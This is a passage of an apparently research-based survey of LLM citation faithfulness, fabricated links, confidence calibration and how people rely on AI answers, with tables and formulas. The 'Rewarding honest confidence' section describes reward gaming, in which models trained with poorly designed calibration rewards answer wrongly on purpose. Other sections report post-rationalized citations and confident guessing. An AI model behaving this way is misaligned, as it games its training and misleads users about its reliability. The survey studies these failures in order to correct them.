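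*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, because the text of the answers stayed the same. Llama 3.1 70B answered ALCE questions with citations that had 61.4% recall and 58.1% precision. A much smaller model then received the answers without the citations and added new ones. Recall fell to 54.8% and precision rose to 65.9%, the opposite of the pattern Saxena and colleagues describe. The same happened with a second large model's answers. The balance between coverage and correctness therefore seems to depend more on how readily a system adds citations than on whether it adds them during or after writing.

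Giving the model search results mattered more than when it wrote the citations. On FEVER, retrieval raised the correctness of citations written during the answer from 27% to 77%.

### Whether the model used the page it cites

A citation can be correct even if the model didn't use the cited page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a chatbot that answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a document that states this. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then looked for a document that matched. They call the second case post-rationalization. It can also lead the model to cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because the word "Berlin" appears there.

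They call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions: the document was among those the model retrieved, it supports the statement, and it causally affected the statement. Checking the page can establish only the second. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, define a source's influence as how much the probability of the output changes when the source changes. A simple way to estimate it is to remove the source and compare:

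$$\text{influence of } d = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all documents}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all documents except } d)$$

Suppose a model gives "23 October" a probability of 0.90 with Utah's calendar in its prompt. If the probability falls to 0.20 without the calendar, the model was relying on it. If it falls only to 0.85, the model would probably have given that date anyway. But a small drop doesn't prove post-rationalization, because another page with the same date could have supplied it. To check, a tester can change the date on every page in the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

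Wallat and colleagues ran an experiment similar to earlier tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and found that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. If a citation is faithful only when it played a part in producing the answer, then citations that a system adds after writing can't be faithful.

A correct citation is enough for a reader checking one claim, but faithfulness matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on the system again. If Utah changes its deadline next year, a model that took the date from the calendar will probably give the new date, while one that answered from memory may give the old date and cite the new calendar for it. Wallat and colleagues add that documents in law and medicine can be too complex for a reader to check easily, so the reader depends more on the system having used them properly.

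They also warn against citations that support only the trivial parts of an answer. When asked how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*, a system put two citations on the word "novel" and three on the title, but none on "three months", the part that answered the question.

### Links to pages that don't exist

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for submitting a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Models often make up references when they write them from memory. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its scholarly references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%.

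Commercial chatbots with web search can invent a source if the model writes out the address itself, which isn't possible in a system that can only cite numbered passages from its own collection. Rao and colleagues tested the links from ten such chatbots. If a link didn't open, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they counted the link as a real page that had since disappeared, and otherwise as fabricated. Depending on the chatbot, 5% to 18% of links didn't open, and 3% to 13% were fabricated by this measure.

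The archive is incomplete, so some of the "fabricated" pages may have existed. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but mistaking real pages for fabricated ones makes the figures too high.

They also report that deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations, fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But they tested only two agents, and Google's, which fabricated 13.3%, supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' links. OpenAI's fabricated 3.5%, less than the average for ordinary search, so the higher rate is evidence about Google's agent rather than deep research in general.

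Dead links are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that tests each address, and let three models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of links that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program gave no clear result for another 10% to 20% of the links the models proposed, often because the site blocks automated visitors. Of 600 such links examined more closely, 11% were dead, so the true rates are probably one or two percentage points higher. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the checks but kept proposing links the program had already rejected.

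The program checks only that a page opens. A model that has to replace a dead link could pick a live page that doesn't support the claim.

### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with web search. A program paired each sentence with its citations. The researchers then tested whether each link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A model judged the last two.

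| Model | Usable reports | Link works | Relevant | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
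| Pixtral Large | 17% | 100% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Apart from the three open models (Pixtral, Llama and OSS-120B), at least 94% of every model's links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who checks only that a link opens a page on the right subject would miss most of the failures.

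Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of searches and other tool calls for two models. The table shows the share of claims with support.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that having too much material to combine overwhelms the models. That is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also write a longer report with more difficult claims, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Most of GPT-5.4's decline comes between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, with little change from 10 to 100. The results have no margins of error.

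Several features of the method probably make the support scores too low:

- If a paragraph has one link at the end, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the link was never meant to support.
- The judge considers each citation separately, so if two pages each support half of a sentence, both citations fail. ALCE would accept them.
- A claim fails if the page doesn't mention it or the judge is uncertain, as well as when the page contradicts it.

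The judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page for the relevance test, so it could have rejected a page whose useful part came later. Onweller and colleagues checked 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions on support by hand. They describe 130 questions, but every success rate is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that each model answered only 30. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, found on three search platforms that the same question can bring different citations each time, so a second run of the study might also give different results.

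Even so, the main result is unlikely to be an artefact. HalluHard used different questions and a different judge, and reported a similar failure rate for Claude Opus 4.5, about 30% compared with 23% here.

### Where an agent loses the source

A deep research system often divides the work between several agents. A searcher summarises or copies from web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone, in which facts and citations can change each time one agent passes them to another. They examined three open systems and compared each agent's output with what that agent had received. They distinguished four kinds of mistake:

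- The agent wrote something its input didn't support.
- It relied on input that had no citation.
- It used cited input but left the citation out.
- It included some of the necessary citations but not all.

In AI-Q, a system from the chip company Nvidia, 3.8% of passages copied from a single page were faulty. The researcher agent's notes, which combine several pages, had mistakes in 70.8% of sentences. The orchestrator agent made mistakes in 30.9% of its sentences, yet 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were traced to it. This is partly because many of the researcher's mistakes never reached the report, and partly because the tracing method works backward from the finished report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If the researcher and the orchestrator both got a sentence wrong, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator.

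Only about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were unsupported statements. In most of the others, the agent had evidence but lost or omitted the citation. A low support score therefore doesn't mean that the rest of a report is false. But in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, 95% of the errors were unsupported statements, often a precise statistic with a link to a source that didn't contain it.

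Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes for AI-Q on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator the copied passages instead of the researcher's notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. Neither change made the reports noticeably worse. The standard errors on recall are three to four points, so chance could explain part of the gain, but both changes are easy to make. The first result also supports selecting evidence before writing.

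### Whether automatic scores carry over to new data

All these measurements need a way to decide whether a passage supports a claim. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight automatic scorers against human labels. The table shows three of them: a general entailment model; BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are; and MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims against documents. Each figure is the chance that the scorer rates a random supported claim above a random unsupported one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

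| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA. Long answers alone don't explain the poor LFQA result, since the model was also the best on HAGRID. None of the eight stayed close to the best on every dataset. Choosing a scorer for each dataset by its average on the others was worse than using the entailment model everywhere. Ding and colleagues recommend testing scorers on a human-labelled sample of the target data. Gao and colleagues did this for ALCE, but their check covers only the kinds of question they used.

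A large language model was a more consistent judge, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92 on the first four datasets, but it cost about 100 times as much. Agreement between two such judges doesn't show that people would agree with them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people. Hirsch and colleagues' judge matched the human verdict on 76% of 50 sentences. That level of agreement is enough to show that the researcher's notes are far less reliable than copied passages, but not to distinguish two systems that are a few points apart.

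## Knowing and saying how sure the model is

Few readers open every citation, so an answer is more useful if it shows which of its claims are doubtful. The system has to estimate how likely a claim is to be true and then put that estimate into words. Models often go wrong at both steps.

### Estimating confidence

The estimate of confidence that takes the least computation uses probabilities the model has already calculated. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get low probabilities because they are long, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. A harder problem is that the same answer can be worded in many ways. If the model divides all its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", each wording looks uncertain even though they all name the same city.

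Software can also prompt the model to rate its confidence, for example as a percentage after its answer. Another method, P(True), has the model judge its own answer and uses the probability it gives to "true". This is like the method Gong and colleagues used, except that P(True) first shows the model several of its other answers.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. It must be trained on questions with known answers, and it tends to work less well on questions unlike those it was trained on.

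Another approach is to ask the same question several times, because details that a model makes up tend to vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question.
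3. A formula measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

In the simpler version, which needs only the text of the answers, the formula is

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. Suppose a model gives Utah's postal deadline as 23 October five times, 4 October three times and 27 October twice. Then

$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

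A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30 nats.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods on six open models and five sets of questions. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, P(True) 0.698, entropy based on exact wording 0.691, and a probe 0.687. The models date from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it may compare better on current models.

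Semantic entropy misses any falsehood that the model repeats consistently. If the training text mostly gave an old deadline for Utah, or the outdated federal page is in the prompt, the model may answer "4 October" all ten times, giving an entropy of zero. This agreement doesn't confirm the date, because answers from the same model aren't independent. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, and not for misconceptions learned in training or systematic mistakes in reasoning.

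The method can also raise false alarms. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

Long answers take more work to check. For biographies, the researchers split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and had the original model answer every question three more times. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each one was true, but it multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

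### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers with similar stated confidence into groups, then compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence in each answer and the outcome:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (q_i - z_i)^2$$

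Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, $q_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower values are better for both measures.

Suppose a model gives ten answers. It is 90% confident in five of them, and four are right. It is 60% confident in the other five, and two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 points, which average to a calibration error of 0.15. The table compares this with two other ways of labelling the same ten answers.

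| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for the first five, 60% for the rest | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% for the first five, 40% for the rest | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

If the model states 60% every time, its calibration error is zero because six of the ten answers are right, but the reader can't tell which six. This strategy has a worse Brier score than the overconfident one. The last row corrects the percentages but keeps the same ranking of answers by confidence. Fixing the ranking is harder because it requires better information about each answer.

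### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

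$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating that probability. The first term grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 90% earns 0.27 and stating 100% earns 0.20. Averaging the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues over all confidence thresholds, with weight $2(1-t)$ for each threshold $t$, gives the same reward.

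The reward for being right is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with only this penalty, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

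Doubling the Brier penalty causes a subtler version of the problem. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes $p(2p - 1)$, where $p$ is the chance of being right. This is negative when $p$ is below half, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. Compared with training for correctness alone, accuracy on one question set fell from 63% to 53% for easy questions and from 21% to 10% for hard ones. On one mathematics set it fell to zero, and on another it hardly changed. Tan and colleagues prove that a Brier weight of up to 1 is safe.

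Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that came with several paragraphs of text, sometimes with the relevant ones removed. The table compares this model's stated confidence with four ways of getting a confidence score from a model trained only to answer correctly. The other tasks were six sets of questions neither model had trained on.

| Source of the confidence score | AUROC, training task | ECE, training task | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
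|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only model, stated percentage | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only model, token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness-only model, probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness-only model, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated percentage | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1% for RLCR and 63.0% for the other model on the training task. Token probabilities ranked the answers well but were far too high, because the model usually reaches an answer while reasoning and is then almost certain to write it. The separate classifier came closest to RLCR but requires running a second large model.

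RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its doubts before giving a percentage. Leaving out the analysis raised the calibration error on the training task from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding it to the correctness-only model lowered that model's error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from RLCR's reward.

On unfamiliar tasks, the RLCR model's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. Damani and colleagues found that the model could also assign high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

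*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason. Before this kind of training, three small models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model outputs, so it can rarely reinforce a low percentage. After RLCR training, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

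The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model beforehand. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for every target value, but it learns reasoning only from the right answers so that it doesn't imitate its mistakes.

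Starting RLCR from this model lowered the calibration error on unfamiliar subjects from 31.2 to 18.2 points, so the percentages were closer to the model's actual accuracy. They were only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to 0.71. *RL-ARC* (2026) takes another approach and also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

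### Putting doubt into words

A single percentage can express a model's confidence in a short answer, but a paragraph may contain a dozen claims with different degrees of support. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text make well-calibrated forecasts when they then answer related questions.

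They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a larger model summarised them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. A claim found in 90% of the paragraphs might become "I am 90% sure". Llama then learned to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, a simulated reader used each new paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and the model received the reward

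$$R = \log(\text{probability the reader gives to the right answer})$$

A deliberately wrong paragraph can't earn a good score here, because the reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on whether the model correctly doubts it.

Human readers' forecasts were much better calibrated with this model's paragraphs than with those of a version trained only for accuracy, and were at least as accurate. The improvement carried over to science questions and biographies, which Band and colleagues tested with simulated readers, though some of the accuracy gain on biographies came from vaguer claims. The researchers also told the readers to ignore what they already knew, which people don't do in ordinary use.

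Words can also be compared with the model's own confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the faithfulness of a single claim as

$$1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|$$

A judge model estimates decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the claim based only on its wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that don't contradict the claim. The score is 1 minus the gap between the two. If 12 of the 20 answers are consistent with "Obama was born in 1961", confidence is 0.6. Stating the year without a hedge has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6, while a hedge that readers take to mean 65% scores 0.95.

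The researchers averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always sounds certain would therefore score 0.5. Without special instructions, five GPT and Gemini models scored 0.52 to 0.57 and never hedged. Telling them to express doubt raised the best score to 0.70, but most scores stayed below 0.6. The models often hedged when their answers were consistent and sounded certain when their answers were inconsistent.

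In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (May 2026), Yona, Geva and Matias describe this as still an open problem. They cite promising results from better prompts, fine-tuning and adjusting models' internal activity, and evidence that reasoning models express confidence better. Measuring how decisive an answer sounds seems easier, since a judge model's ratings of short answers had a correlation of 0.88 with people's ratings in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

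Yona, Geva and Matias argue that making a model's wording match its confidence is more achievable than eliminating errors, because the model only has to report how sure it is, whether or not its answer is correct. But a model that consistently gives the wrong deadline would still state it confidently. They call such cases "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can fix them. A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help readers spot these errors either, since it applies equally to every answer.

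The wording should also show why the model is unsure. A voter who reads "I don't remember Utah's deadline" knows to look it up, whereas if the answer is "it depends on where you live", they know to say where they live.

### The cost of declining to answer

A model can use any confidence score to decide when to abstain, by declining every question that scores below a cutoff. Coverage is the share of questions the model still attempts, and selective risk is its error rate on those. In the example of ten answers, declining the five less certain ones cuts coverage to 50% and selective risk from 40% to 20%, but it also discards two of the six right answers.

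Yona and colleagues estimated this loss for a more realistic case. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to discard 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it would give about 36 right answers and 2 wrong ones and decline 62, including 39 it could have answered correctly.

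Better ranking reduces the share of right answers lost, to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and less than 5% at 0.95 or above. Published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never be able to separate their true and false answers perfectly. Others think models already contain a usable signal of truth that researchers haven't yet learned to extract.

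Yona and colleagues propose giving uncertain answers with a suitable hedge instead of declining to answer. If each answer in a group has a 60% chance of being right, declining them all withholds the roughly 60% that are true, while stating them all flatly presents the other 40% as fact. Hedging gives readers the information and warns them that it may be wrong. It works best when the reader can check the answer or a mistake would do little harm. For a voter with one chance to post a form, "probably 27 October" is still a harmful answer if the deadline is the 23rd. Whether hedging is better than declining also depends on how readers respond to hedges.

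### Asking for the missing detail

When a question is incomplete, the model can ask for the missing information. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) tested how often models do this. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any responses. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that didn't identify the key person or thing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

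| Response | Complete question | Key referent missing |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for the detail or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |

The models asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete questions and guessed on most of the rest. Among the answers they attempted, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, so the total share of wrong answers fell by only four points even though the models attempted far fewer questions. All five models asked for clarification at similar rates, between 32% and 36%, but their error rates rose by different amounts, from 41.7% to 60.0% for Gemma 3 27B and only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

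The model's wording rarely showed that it was guessing. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Wrong answers to incomplete questions had a hedge 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but hedging separated right from wrong answers only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.56. The model stated what it was assuming or mentioned the missing context in only 27 of 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions, so a reader would usually have no sign that it had filled in part of the question.

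These results may not apply to the leading chatbots, because Sadi and colleagues tested no proprietary models and turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest available level. They also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged them from asking questions. Some shortened questions still contained strong clues and others almost none. Fourteen questions referred to answer options the models never saw. Even without those questions, the error rate rose from 34.1% to 48.8%.

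The scoring in this study shows how easily a test can discourage a model from asking for clarification. Two raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both graded for correctness, yet both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong. The researchers found the problem in a later audit and relabelled 247 replies as abstentions. An automatic grader that accepts only the reference answer would mark every such request as wrong.

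Asking a clarifying question requires an extra message from the user, and it isn't always necessary. If the user's question has two possible meanings, the model can answer both. The voter's question has dozens of possible answers, so asking for the voter's state is better.

Repeated sampling could help detect such cases. If a model answers "Can I still register to vote by post?" for a different state each time, its answers will differ even if it can give every state's rule correctly, and they will agree once the question includes "in Utah". But if the model always answers for the same state, its answers will agree from the start, and the system will have no sign that it should ask which state the user means.

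## How people read and use the answers

Even an answer with an appropriate hedge and a supporting citation can mislead a reader who ignores both. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both overreliance, which is following a model's wrong answers, and underreliance, which is rejecting its right ones.

### What average accuracy hides

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. One reader accepts everything and ends up with 90 right answers. Another rejects all ten wrong answers but also nine of the right ones, and ends up with 91. Their scores are almost the same, but the first reader would follow the model into any mistake. For questions of this kind,

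$$\text{reader's accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy, $r$ is the share of its right answers that the reader follows, and $w$ is the share of its wrong answers that the reader follows. If a new design raises $r$ and $w$ together, people have become more trusting, not better at judging. For open questions the second term is smaller, because rejecting a wrong deadline doesn't tell anyone the right one.

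Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured both shares with 404 US crowdworkers. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources. One group worked without AI. Another also saw answers from a fictional search assistant that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. The assistant was right on four of the eight questions.

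On the questions the assistant got right, seeing its answers raised people's accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5%. On those it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 64.7% to 33.0%. One likely reason is that the assistant replaced their own research. People without the assistant reported searching the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who had it.

Overall, the group with the assistant did worse, at 63.9% compared with 74.2%, largely because the assistant was wrong so often. An assistant that was right more than about 75% of the time would have helped on average, if people had behaved the same way with it. Today's leading chatbots pass that mark on many kinds of question, so they can make people more accurate overall while making them less accurate on the questions the chatbots get wrong.

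### Hedged and confident wording

Two more groups in the same experiment saw the same answers, but with a hedge at the start of half the answers. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were right.

Even so, first-person hedges in the assistant's answers raised people's accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, but that increase could be due to chance. The table compares people's accuracy with and without a hedge.

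| Hedge | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

Within each group, the impersonal hedge changed people's answers more, including on questions where the assistant was right. The first-person group did better overall partly because it was also more careful with wrong answers that had no hedge, getting 43.6% of those questions right compared with about 33% in the other groups. Occasional first-person expressions of doubt may have made people check all the assistant's answers. This breakdown was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. The first-person group was also less willing to use the assistant again.

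The exact phrase that introduces an answer can greatly affect whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for several dozen phrases. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", although the two phrases look like synonyms. For "I would answer it's", which states no level of confidence, the rate was 68%, the same as for "I'm fairly sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

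A hedge affects readers much less when a full answer follows it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a paragraph and several links followed the hedge, and people still agreed with 73% of the answers hedged in the first person. Some of that agreement would have happened anyway, since people with no assistant gave the same answer as the assistant 58% of the time.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, looked at both the length and the wording of explanations. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so most of the information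 about which answers were doubtful did not reach readers.

People were most confident in answers with explanations of roughly 60 to 115 words, less confident with explanations of 24 to 34 words, and least confident with a single sentence that gave no reasons. The longer explanations didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, where 0.5 is chance.

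When the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved in both calibration and ranking. But on the multiple-choice questions, where people also chose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate. Across these experiments, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Good hedges helped people recognize which answers to doubt, but people knew too little about the subjects to find better ones. In practice, a hedge helps most when the reader can check the answer elsewhere.

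### Explanations, links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations and source links affect people's use of a model's answers. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Everyone saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, and half of those answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three source links, or with both. The table shows how often people's final answers were right.

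| Theta's answer came with | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Showing both removed most of the protection that links gave on their own, possibly because a good explanation made the links seem unnecessary.

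The best choice depends on how often the model is right. If people's behaviour stayed the same, links alone would give the highest accuracy for a model that is right less than about 57% of the time, and links with an explanation would be better above that. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people would get about 74% of the questions right with links and an explanation and 69% with links alone, but 90% if they accepted every answer. Less reliance on the model therefore isn't always better, although the comparison is unfair to the participants because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong and used answers that were wrong half the time.

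Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the answer to the Brazil question was yes, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million out of 430 million. People still agreed with 69.7% of these self-contradicting answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but they arose naturally in three particular questions, and something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

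These results probably show links at their best, because Kim and colleagues found that all the linked pages were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. In Onweller and colleagues' tests of research reports, by contrast, many cited pages didn't support the claims attached to them. A link to such a page could make a wrong answer look better while giving the reader nothing useful to check.

### How often people open the links

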